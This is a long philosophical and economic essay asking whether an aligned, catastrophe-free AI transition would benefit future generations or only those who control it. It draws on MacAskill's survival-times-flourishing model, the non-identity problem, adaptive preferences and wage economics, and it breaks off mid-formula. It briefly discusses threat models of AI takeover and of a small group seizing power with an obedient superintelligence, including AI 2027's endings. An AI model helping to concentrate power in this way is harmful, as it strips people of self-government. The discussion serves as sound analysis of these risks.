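# Would a Successful AI Transition Benefit Future People, or Only Those Who Control It?

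## What does it mean for the AI transition to succeed, and what is assumed about posterity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions differ on how well it must do it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set a higher standard in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), requiring performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. A text on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as AI better at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans.

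The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most of the work and making many of the decisions. It could be slow or fast. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favours a gradual transition to give people and institutions time to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will more likely than not happen within a decade, unless governments and companies agree to slow down. At that speed, whoever happens to be in charge would settle many questions before most people had time to adapt.

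In the narrow and most common sense, the AI transition succeeds if AGI and superintelligence arrive and no catastrophe follows, where catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of control to AI systems. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its makers or users intend, whoever they are and whether or not those goals are good. It can be perfectly aligned with a hospital board or with a general planning a coup.

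Future people are those who do not exist now but will live after the transition. The nearest are children born in the 2040s, many of whose parents are already alive. *What We Owe the Past*, a critical essay in the journal *Logos*, quotes MacAskill's figure of eighty trillion future people, which assumes that the population stays at its present size and that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The essay also cites his concession that "we cannot give genuine political power to future people" and his proposal that the living act as their trustees.

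Future people may also include digital minds, meaning AI systems whose lives can go well or badly, if such systems are possible. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society to build vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether they are sentient.

### From safety to benefit

Most people who think about advanced AI assume that if it goes safely, posterity gains. Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

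1. Humanity avoids catastrophe.
2. Aligned AI does most of the work, and society becomes very rich.
3. The wealth passes down, as earlier wealth did.
4. Later generations are therefore better off.

Few writers fully set out the assumption that a successful AI transition would benefit future people, because they usually treat it as background. Google researchers open *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) with the hope that AGI will speed up science, raise productivity and help with humanity's most pressing problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject a bolder version, which they describe as common among people who expect superintelligence. On that view, either we fail to align AI and lose everything, or we succeed and "use it to solve all of our other problems".

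History gives the inference some support. Penicillin and high-yield crops have helped enormous numbers of people born after scientists developed them. If AI compresses another century of such inventions into a few years, it could create enough abundance to give everyone a life "that today's billionaires would envy", as MacAskill and Moorhouse put it. But it is doubtful whether everyone would get such a life.

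Wealth passes down to somebody, but not necessarily to most people. If AI replaces most human labour, income goes mainly to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it, and ownership is already much more concentrated than income. The heir to a chip company and the child of two redundant accountants both belong to posterity. Ordinary opinion seems to track the difference. In a US poll covered in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 55% of those who thought AI would benefit everyone economically were optimistic about its long-term impact, while 69% of those who doubted it were pessimistic. (Cheerful people may of course be cheerful about both questions, so the poll does not establish which belief drives the other.)

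If "we" use aligned AI to solve our problems, a particular government or company will in practice be giving the instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse list human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a danger alongside takeover by AI. Alignment does nothing to reduce the danger of human takeover, because an obedient AI is more useful for seizing a country than an unreliable one.

Even a fair and well-governed start might leave later people unable to change course. Earlier generations repealed many of the bad laws they inherited, but advanced AI might make some arrangements much harder to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of treaties that machines enforce indefinitely, "even if both parties came to regret them".

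People can also be rich without having a good life. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill recalls Cockaigne, the medieval fantasy of a land with endless food, sex and youth. A medieval peasant would probably take a rich country today for Cockaigne, but the people who live there don't think it perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future can look very advanced and still fall far short of what was possible.

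Digital minds would make the gap starker. Their owners would have reason to design them solely for output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to broiler chickens, which are bred for fast growth and have no say in it. If AI workers can suffer, a society's wealth could depend on the misery of a large part of posterity.

A defender of the inference could reply that if alignment succeeds, superintelligent advisers will sort out distribution and the rest afterwards. They might help a good deal, but someone has to ask them to, and a group that has just gained control of the most powerful technology in the world may not want advice on how to give up that control. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some problems arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

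### Survival times flourishing

In August 2025 MacAskill published *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a series from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill models the expected value of the long-run future as the chance that we survive this century (Surviving, or S) multiplied by the value of the future if we do (Flourishing, or F).

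MacAskill and Philip Trammell derive the model in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025). On their scale extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, where "best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th centile of one's own probability distribution over how valuable things could turn out. Expected value is then

P(survival) × value given survival + P(no survival) × value given no survival.

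Everything after the plus sign is roughly zero by definition, so it can be dropped. MacAskill and Trammell also omit the chance of surviving later centuries from comparisons, because they treat it as something nobody can now affect. This leaves S × F.

In the model, a future counts as "non-survival" if something this century all but guarantees that its value will be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. This includes both extinction by a pandemic and a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that leaves people alive. If AI systems took permanent control and happened to build something of real value, that would be a catastrophe for humanity, but it would still count as survival.

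MacAskill's illustration puts survival (S) at 80% and flourishing (F) at 10%, which makes the future worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Raising survival by ten points increases this to 9% (0.9 × 0.1), while raising flourishing by ten points increases it to 16% (0.8 × 0.2). The gain from flourishing is eight times as large because a gain in either factor is multiplied by the other.

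The contrast is greater when we compare equal shares of each problem. Removing a hundredth of the 20% risk adds 0.002 to S and 0.0002 to the product. Removing a hundredth of the 90% shortfall adds 0.009 to F and 0.0072 to the product, which is 36 times as much.

These inputs are illustrative. MacAskill put his own estimate of the risk a little below 20% in a reply to readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* on the forum LessWrong. How good the future will be is even more disputed. If survival is 65% and flourishing is 50%, a one-percentage-point gain in flourishing is worth only 1.3 times as much as the same gain in survival.

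A less prominent calculation in the supplement may matter more for posterity. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Flourishing then averages 10% and the risk of catastrophe 20%, as before. Now suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This is 19 times as likely in a badly run world, so the probability that the world is badly run rises from 50% to 95%, and expected flourishing falls from 10% to 1.9%.

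On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell mention that if very efficient algorithms are possible, AI takeover becomes more likely, but so does a future that gets a great deal out of its computers. They think the pessimistic effect is stronger but call the matter debatable. It seems plausible that a society that only just avoids disaster has got other things wrong too, which would weaken the inference at its first step.

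*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's reply to the series, objects to a related model in which every factor lies between zero and one. The critic argues that some futures would be worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe or denies digital beings any moral consideration. S × F allows for such futures because F is an average that can include negative values. But MacAskill and Trammell assume that the average is positive. If F were −10%, raising survival from 80% to 90% would move the product from −0.08 to −0.09, so a safer transition would make the future worse in expectation.

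The model has no term for who receives the value. MacAskill and Trammell measure value by how much better or worse the universe is for having contained intelligent life from Earth. A future at 10% might consist of billions of fairly good lives under governments that people chose, or of a few magnificent estates and a large population of dependants. F is the same in both cases if the total value is the same.

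F can be calculated using any theory of value, including one that rates a future lower for inequality or servitude. But because F is a single number, a low F doesn't show whether resources were wasted or people were excluded. This makes little difference to MacAskill's purpose, which is to decide what kind of work deserves priority, but it matters a good deal when asking whether later generations are the beneficiaries.

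### Three kinds of capture

Capture means that a small group and its chosen successors keep the gains of the transition, or the power to decide how to use them. A group can capture income, decisions or values, and any one without the others.

When a group captures income, the returns from AI go to a few owners and then to their heirs. Elections may continue as before, and a majority could still vote to tax the owners. A group that captures decisions, however, has the power to direct the AI and, with it, the police and the army. It might be generous with money, but the rest of the population could not force it to be.

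Capture of values means that one group's convictions keep governing how people live, possibly long after its members have died. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a regime that stores a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Under such a regime, even the founders' grandchildren, with all the wealth and titles, might be unable to change the rules.

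One kind of capture tends to lead to another. Money buys influence, and a loyal machine army that wins power for its owners can also preserve their opinions. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. For example, a tax on capital does little to check an unelected council, and elections are of little use if an AI will not obey the winner.

### The comfortable wards case

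The comfortable wards case is an invented example in which a small group takes control of decisions but everyone is well provided for. In the 2030s, a council of twelve officials and executives obtains a superintelligence that does exactly what the council intends. Nobody dies in the process. The AI takes over farming, medicine, manufacturing and policing, and the council gives every person on Earth a house, excellent health care and an allowance that rises each year. When a council member dies, the other eleven choose a replacement.

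Ana, born in 2071, paints, travels, brings up two children and says whatever she wants about the council. She cannot vote for its members or stand for a seat, and no court can overrule it. A strike would be pointless because the council needs nobody's labour, and there is no other country to move to. Her allowance has never fallen, but the council could halve it tomorrow, and she and all her neighbours together could not stop it.

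This transition has succeeded completely by the narrow definition. The AI is aligned, there has been no catastrophe, and later generations have received the wealth, though only at the council's discretion.

One of the two endings of AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in 2025, comes close to this. In that ending, the United States slows AI development and solves alignment. A small committee of company leaders and government officials controls the resulting superintelligence, which gives it power over the fate of humanity. The public gets the AI too, and growth and prosperity follow, but only because the committee happens to use its power mostly for good.

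Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describe the earlier scenario as ending badly either way, in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. In the sequel, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent on alignment, spreading the technology's power widely, and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the concentration of AI power in countries and companies, along with loss of control, among the safety problems the plan should reduce. For Kokotajlo's team, at least, a successful transition now requires more than everyone surviving it.

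Ana might not understand the complaint. She is healthy and rich by any earlier standard, and if the transition had gone differently, other people would almost certainly have been born instead of her.

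## When does someone not yet born count as having benefited?

Ana owes her existence to the council. Her grandmother, a radiologist in Porto, lost her job to the AI in 2036, moved to the coast on her new allowance and married a man she met there. If a group of parliaments had taken charge of the technology instead and phased it in slowly, her grandmother would have kept reading scans for another ten years and either married a colleague or stayed single. Neither Ana's father nor Ana would have existed.

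Even couples who met in both worlds would have different children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a split-second delay probably changes which sperm reaches the egg. An AI transition would change jobs, homes and bedtimes everywhere at once. Derek Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) adds that such effects keep spreading instead of fading. By 2150, almost nobody alive would have existed if the transition had gone differently. The only exceptions would be people conceived before the two worlds diverged and kept alive by medicine for more than a century.

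### The non-identity problem

The non-identity problem starts from a principle many people accept, that "what is bad must be bad for someone", in Parfit's phrase. Ana's life is well worth living, and if the council had not seized power, she would never have been born. So the seizure was not worse for her or for anyone else born long afterwards. If the principle is right, their fate gives us no reason to call the seizure bad.

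The argument does just as much damage to the optimist. Suppose the transition goes wonderfully, and people in 2150 live for two hundred years in excellent health under governments they chose. Without it, none of them would have existed. If a benefit has to leave someone better off than she would otherwise have been, the transition has benefited none of them. By the same reasoning, the discovery of penicillin did not benefit anyone born long after it. (A dose of penicillin still benefits the child who swallows it, since she already exists.)

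The point about doses applies to the council too. Its seizure of power affected who would be born, but Ana has existed since about 2070, and the council could have held an election in any year since then. If an election would improve her life, each refusal to hold one leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. So the non-identity problem is a much stronger defense of founding decisions than of continuing rule. It is most troublesome if the founders make their arrangements impossible to revise.

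A few philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin grants that a choice can make things go much worse, but denies that it can be wrong if it is worse for no one. He admits that this is hard to believe in a case where a risky energy policy kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later, but defends it because he finds every other solution less plausible.

The non-identity problem seems to have little influence on most non-philosophers. In the online survey *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, 135 respondents mentioned non-identity when they explained their choice between a contraception programme and mosquito control. Of these, 116 (86%) said it had not influenced their answer, and 14 said it had determined their answer. But many participants also rejected philosophers' usual premise that people cannot complain about a choice without which they would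 not exist, so some of them may have dismissed the problem without solving it.

### Benefit without comparison

Elizabeth Harman (2004) argues in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* that an action can harm someone without leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. In Harman's main example, we adopt a lax policy on radioactive waste because it saves us some trouble. The waste deforms babies and gives young adults fatal cancers, but the policy also changes daily life so much that none of the victims would have existed without it. Harman holds that the policy still harms them, because it causes pain, bodily damage and early death. Harman compares their lives with life in a healthy bodily state, and someone can fall short of that even if she never had a chance of being healthy.

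The victims also owe every good thing in their lives to the policy. Harman accepts this, but points out that a safe policy would have given similar goods to other people without giving them cancer. It also doesn't matter whether the victims are glad that we chose as we did. Harman imagines a man whose imprisonment in a Nazi camp deepened his understanding of life so much that he would not wish it away, though his captors still harmed him.

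Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Parfit similarly calls a life worth living an "existential benefit" to the person who has it, even though she would not have missed it if she had never existed. He compares this with death, where killing someone harms her because the rest of her life would have been good, although being dead is not a way of being badly off. In the same way, existence can be good for Ana although non-existence would not have been bad for her.

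This preserves the claim that later people can benefit from an AI transition, but it sets a very low bar for benefiting them. A council that bred ten billion people for lives of drudgery just worth living would give each of them an existential benefit. Harman's account, at least if it extends to digital minds, would count their suffering as harm, but Ana has no injuries or traumas for it to count. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* is broader and counts people as harmed if they are either worse off or badly off, but Ana is neither.

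Parfit deals with this by comparing the sizes of the benefits. He imagines Clare, who can conceive a child now who will die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Sarah can only have children who will die at forty. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare should wait, although both women would be giving an actual child the same life. Parfit concludes that Clare's mistake cannot lie in what she does to her child. It lies in how much more she could have given another one. (Harman replies to a similar pair of cases that both mothers harm their children, but one has a much stronger reason to go ahead, because she would otherwise have to give up conceiving altogether.)

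Under Parfit's Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits the people in it less than the other would have benefited the people in that outcome. Ana's world is worse in this way if the parliaments would have given other people better lives. Those other people, who never exist in Ana's world, have no complaint. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create a woman called Eve and give her sixty happy years. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and so cannot object. Parfit accepts that merely possible people cannot complain, but thinks that we can also do good by giving actual people something to be grateful for.

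### Whoever happens to be alive

People who say that AI will benefit "future generations" do not usually have particular individuals in mind. *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen, 2023) describes a castaway whose message in a bottle promises $10,000 to "you", meaning whoever finds it. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of a description. On this reading, an AI transition benefits the people of 2150 if whoever is alive then has a better life than whoever would otherwise have been alive.

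Räsänen borrows a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare about Tess, a safety officer who gets drivers to wear seat belts. A year later, injuries from car accidents are less severe. But fastening a belt takes a few seconds, which changes who crashes into whom, and most of that year's victims would have got home unhurt if Tess had not intervened. She has still done her job, which was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

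Boonin finds Tess's aim ambiguous. She might want victims to suffer less damage, or to be in better health after the crash. She could achieve the second aim by redirecting accidents towards exceptionally healthy people, but that does not seem to improve road safety.

Räsänen responds with an example about a contaminated water supply. An inspector can send the water to a rich suburb, where it will reduce some residents' health from 100 to 90, or to a poor district, where it will reduce some residents' health from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks the inspector should choose the suburb, because the victims there will end up healthier than victims in the poor district would, even though they lose more. That may be the right choice, but perhaps only because the poor district's residents are already worse off and exist whatever the inspector does. The example therefore gives weaker support to a rule about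 choosing who will exist.

Boonin also objects that Hare's view would require a doctor with too many applicants to accept the healthiest ones, so that "my patients" would be as healthy as possible. Räsänen replies that the doctor is giving out benefits while the inspector is preventing harm, and that having children is more like the inspector's case.

This dispute matters in practice once a government can select embryos or design digital minds. The government could then make "the people of 2150" happier by creating people with cheerful temperaments, without changing schools, wages or freedoms. That would satisfy the *de dicto* test, but few people would call it a successful transition.

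The remaining reply is that a world with better lives is better, whether or not it is better for anyone. Parfit took this impersonal view in the 1980s and later called it "a bad mistake". If we judge a world by its total wellbeing, we get what he named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. AI could make this a practical question, because copying a digital mind might cost little more than the computer it runs on. If we use average wellbeing instead, having a very happy child is bad when everyone else is even happier.

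Some theorists hold that adding a life improves the world only if that life is above a critical level of wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can imply it is better to add lives that are worse than nothing than lives that are worth living but below that level. A plainer drawback of impersonal value, shared by F in MacAskill's model, is that it ranks worlds without identifying who benefits.

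Combining Parfit's existential benefits with the *de dicto* reading is more useful. A transition benefits later generations if the people alive then have lives that are good for them and better than the lives other people would have had in their place. The improvement should come from their circumstances, since otherwise a government could pass the test by breeding people who are easy to please.

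### Better off than what?

The comparison depends on what would have happened instead. The following figures for Ana's life in 2100 are invented and in today's money. The average person now lives on $20,000 a year, and a decent life costs $30,000. Without advanced AI, growth of 2% a year would have raised the average to about $87,000 by 2100. The AI economy produces $2 million per person, and the council gives Ana the equivalent of $150,000, including her house and health care. The table also shows what would happen if the council gave her only $60,000.

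| Baseline | Income to compare | Ana on $150,000 | Ana on $60,000 | Her lack of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | $87,000 | Better off | Worse off | A loss if her country would have been a democracy |
| Today's level | $20,000 | Better off | Better off | A loss compared with today's voters, but not with people under a dictatorship |
| A decent life | $30,000 | Above the line | Above the line | Depends on whether a decent life includes a say in government |
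| An equal share of what was available | $2 million | Far worse off | Far worse off | A loss |

Using today's level as the baseline overstates AI's benefit, because it counts growth that would have happened anyway. The no-AI baseline avoids this and is the natural one for asking whether AI did any good, but nobody can observe a world without AI. If growth in that world had been only 0.5% a year, average income in 2100 would have been about $29,000, and even the less generous council would have left Ana better off. That world might have been even worse if it had suffered a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

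A threshold can be applied without guessing what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock proposes a "decent minimum", which a life meets if it holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Critics ask who decides where the line falls, and whether it should rise as societies get richer. Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't account for how much better a life could be above it. If $30,000 were enough to bring Ana up to the minimum, the council would meet the standard even if it spent the other $1,970,000 on monuments to itself.

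In the original case, Ana's income falls short of only the fair-share baseline. Using that baseline requires an account of fairness, of which an equal split is only the simplest, and an estimate of what was really available. If the parliaments' slower transition would have produced only $500,000 per person by 2100, the $2 million figure overstates what Ana missed. Even then, she would have received less than a third of an equal share.

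The no-AI baseline tests whether later people gained anything from AI, while the fair-share baseline tests whether someone withheld most of the gains from them. On the original figures, AI made Ana richer, but the council shortchanged her. A claim that the transition "benefited future generations" could be true of her and still leave out how much the council withheld.

### What makes a life go well

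Income is only a stand-in for how well someone's life goes. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Preference-satisfaction theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and their lists usually include knowledge, friendship and achievement.

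Ana does well by all of these standards if she is cheerful, likes her life and has good friends. A hedonist counts her lack of a vote as a loss only if it makes her unhappy, and a preference theorist only if she wants one. An objective-list theorist can count it as a loss anyway, if self-government is on the list.

In a society that is still poor or ill, these disagreements hardly affect what a government should do. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains that goods such as health, wealth and autonomy are useful for many different goals. For example, hedonists and preference theorists normally agree that health is good for a person, although neither values it for its own sake.

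The agreement is likely to break down when technology can optimise lives much more strongly. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might resemble "some kind of undifferentiated state of bliss", with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. A preference theorist would see less and less value in it, and an objective-list theorist would find no friendship or achievement. Forethought compares today's moral agreement to two people who have walked ten metres from the same spot and are bound to be close together, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

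We can be fairly confident that curing malaria would benefit people in 2150, but much less confident about any plan to perfect their lives. A council that told its AI in 2040 to maximise pleasure would risk the welfare of everyone's descendants on one disputed theory of what makes a life good. Letting people choose for themselves would reduce that risk, but their choices are a good guide to what benefits them only if they want what is good for them.

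### Adapted and designed approval

The social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. People form them when they stop wanting what they cannot have, usually without noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a starker example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had apparently felt no anger about their situation, because they had known nothing else. If getting what they wanted was enough for their lives to go well, their deprivation would count as less of a problem because they expected so little.

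Nussbaum answers by asking what people are able to do and be, using a list of central capabilities that includes taking part in politics. Critics find it paternalistic for a philosopher to overrule what poor women say about their own lives. Nussbaum can reply that capabilities are options, so someone who has the vote is free not to use it. Elster suggests a related test. If someone is free to do otherwise and knows it, necessity cannot explain her preference. By that test, we can learn little from Ana's indifference to elections until she has the chance to vote in one.

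A government with enough control over how minds develop could create people who never want what it denies them, rather than people who learn to stop wanting it. It might select embryos for docility, or give every toddler an AI tutor that praises the government. Digital minds would be even easier to shape this way. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that designers could make digital minds that never complain and that enjoy forms of servitude that might still be bad for them. Past reforms depended heavily on mistreated people protesting and organising, which minds designed to be content would not do.

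Some philosophers, such as Petersen in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defend designing intelligent robots that want to serve human ends. If the robots enjoy the work and their owners enjoy the results, it is hard to identify anyone who loses.

Adam Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that willing AI servants lose their autonomy. Bales makes the example as favourable to servitude as possible. The AIs are about as intelligent as humans, love serving, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they began to exist, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. But they have no desires unconnected with their service.

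One of Bales's objections is that the servants' wants depend on what humans want. They vacuum because a human wants a clean room and drive because a human wants to be somewhere else. Bales compares them to the deferential wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Even she has some wishes of her own. Someone who always checks what another person wants before wanting anything herself barely governs her own life, and Bales thinks she also fails to respect her own worth.

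Bales also objects to where the desires come from. Everyone has desires with outside causes, so this objection requires a way to tell manipulation from upbringing. On the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, the problem is desires that a person is practically unable to shed. Bales prefers the view that a creator shows disrespect by directing someone's agency toward the creator's own wishes.

The two accounts have different implications for human beings whom a government has made loyal. Suppose the council engineers Ana's children to adore it but leaves their other desires alone. On Mele's account, they may keep most of their autonomy, since one unshakeable desire among many need not dominate a life. On Bales's account, the council has disrespected them, however varied their other desires are.

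Someone who defends creating AI servants can appeal to the non-identity problem: a freer AI would have been a different AI, so the servant is not worse off for having been created as it was. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table may wrong her even if the meal does her no harm. Bales also cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery for $50,000. The child has a life worth living and would never have existed without the contract, but the couple still wrong the child by creating someone who will lack a central part of a flourishing life.

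This argument assumes that autonomy is good for the servants themselves, and Bales admits that applying a human ideal to AIs may be a mistake. A hedonist would see no problem, because the servants are joyful. Preference theorists have more difficulty, because by their measure a mind that wants only to fold laundry has an almost perfect life and takes very little to satisfy. They could count only preferences that survive careful reflection, but a competent designer would make sure the servants' preferences did. To avoid this conclusion, they need to consider how a preference was formed, as Bales does, or accept that some things are good for people who do not want them.

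### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who in the 1970s imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They could seem to write a great poem or to love someone who loved them back, and they would not remember plugging in. If only experiences matter to how well a life goes, everyone with an ordinary life should plug in. But most people refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84% in a study by Dan Weijers and 71% in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

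Later experiments cast doubt on people's reasons for refusing. About a third of the people who turned down the machine in Weijers's study ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that it might break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families, which are a moral reason to refuse but do not show that life in the machine would be worse for the person in it. Philosophers did no better than laypeople in a study by Guido Löhr, where such failures affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

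Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's question by asking people to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and could leave. Only 13% chose reality when their real life was in a high-security prison, and opinion was split roughly in half in the less grim versions. Even in those versions, far fewer people insisted on reality than in Nozick's. De Brigard concludes that much of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are.

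Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine. A small majority, 55%, thought she should choose the machine. So the hedonist can fairly reply to Nozick that people's refusal to enter the machine is only weak evidence that reality is good for them in itself.

Other versions compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one simulated. In an experiment by Richard Rowland, over 90% of participants preferred the real life for a stranger, but he did not let them answer that the lives were equally good. Someone who thinks hedonism is probably true could still choose the real life in case it is false, since both lives are equally pleasant.

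A contented subject of the council, such as Ana, sees the world as it is but feels better about it than she perhaps should. Her situation is closer to taking an "experience pill", which changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive, than to entering a simulation like the experience machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested both in *Nozick's experience machine*, and found that 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. People seem to be less attached to having appropriate feelings than to living in the real world. But they were choosing a pill for themselves, which is quite different from a government choosing their feelings for them.

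Status quo bias also weakens one of the council's best defences, which is that its subjects approve of it. If people tend to stay in whatever life they have, we should expect most of the subjects to prefer the council, just as they might have preferred a parliament had they grown up with one. The finding that helps the hedonist answer Nozick therefore makes Ana's approval weaker evidence that her life is the better one.

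### Life without needed work

Even without designed contentment, a rich AI society might leave people with little to do that matters. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world in which technology makes more than paid work unnecessary. A pill could keep people fit without exercise, and an AI could choose their furniture better than they could. Bostrom suggests that people could still set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, and that some tasks would matter because another person wants a human to do them.

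The philosopher John Danaher is more hostile to paid work. *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, and that we should welcome a future in which people no longer need jobs. But Danaher worries that human effort will stop making a difference to what happens in the world. As a remedy, he favours a life built around games and crafts, where people can still develop skills and achieve things by standards they set together.

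These proposals would suit Ana well enough. She paints although the AI paints better, and she brings up her children herself because they are hers. A hedonist need not see any loss of purpose if she enjoys her days, but an objective-list theorist might think her life lacks achievements such as curing a disease or feeding a town. Self-government could fill part of that gap, but the council does not allow it. Ana and her neighbours would have a reason to choose their own policies even though an AI might well choose better ones.

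## Would the wealth from advanced AI reach later generations by default?

Ana's allowance depends on the council's generosity. Most people who expect later generations to gain from AI expect it to happen through ordinary economic growth, which doesn't require anyone to be generous. Companies compete, goods get cheaper, wages rise, and children grow up in a richer country than their parents did. Later generations gained from electricity and the tractor in much this way, without anyone planning it.

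### How little inventors keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the value of the new technology they brought to market since the Second World War. Most of the rest went to buyers through lower prices.

*Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that Nordhaus looked for profits above the normal return on investment and risk. He estimated that innovators keep 7% of the gain from an innovation in its first year, and that their advantage then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy or improve on the product. Society keeps gaining after that advantage is gone, so their share of the lifetime gain is well below 7%. If we discount later gains at about 9% a year, that share is 0.07 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20), or 2.2%.

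The average covers very different industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of the gain, while weather forecasters keep almost none. Investors have also misjudged how much companies can keep. According to NBER, the rise in technology shares in the late 1990s would have made sense if the new companies could keep 90% of the value they created, a share worth about $6 trillion. On Nordhaus's estimates, their share was worth about $400 billion.

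Early figures for AI look similar. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue was about $14 billion. Even if all of that had been profit from Americans, consumers would have kept 92% of the combined value. Collis had earlier estimated about 93% for 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the surplus estimate to $183 billion in July 2026, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

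The typical user valued the tools much less than the average suggests. Half would have given them up for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The survey also leaves out what businesses pay for AI and what workers lose to it, so a translator who gets $124 a month of value from a chatbot but loses a $4,000 salary to it would count as better off.

A more important limit for later generations is that Nordhaus's 2.2% figure covers only profits above the normal return. If the normal return is 10%, a company that earns 10% on a robot factory adds nothing to the figure, though its owners still receive that income. Innovators could therefore keep almost nothing for their ideas while the owners of machines took most of the world's income. Lower prices would still help everyone else if they had money to spend.

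### Why wages spread the gains

Most people have received their share of wealth through wages. Economists use "capital" for everything productive besides labour, such as tools, factories and computers. A workshop with more hammers than carpenters gains more from another carpenter than from another hammer. As owners accumulated capital, they had to compete for people to work with it, and wages rose.

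Labour's share of American income stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Output grew enormously over that time, so a steady share meant much higher pay.

Wages also reached people whose parents had nothing to leave them. Shares and land pass down within families, but almost every child grows up able to work, so each generation had a valuable asset it didn't need to inherit. Workers saved part of their pay for retirement, and the machines bought with those savings made the next generation's work more valuable.

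In December 2025, Philip Trammell, who helped derive the S × F model, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI would break this mechanism. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 bestseller held that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. He reasoned that the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital raised wages and lowered the return on capital. But they think he will be right once machines can replace workers completely.

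### Complements, substitutes and the capital share

Capital and labour are complements, in the sense that matters here, if having much more of one mainly makes the other more valuable. They are substitutes if extra capital can do the work of missing labour. Economists often describe the difference with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

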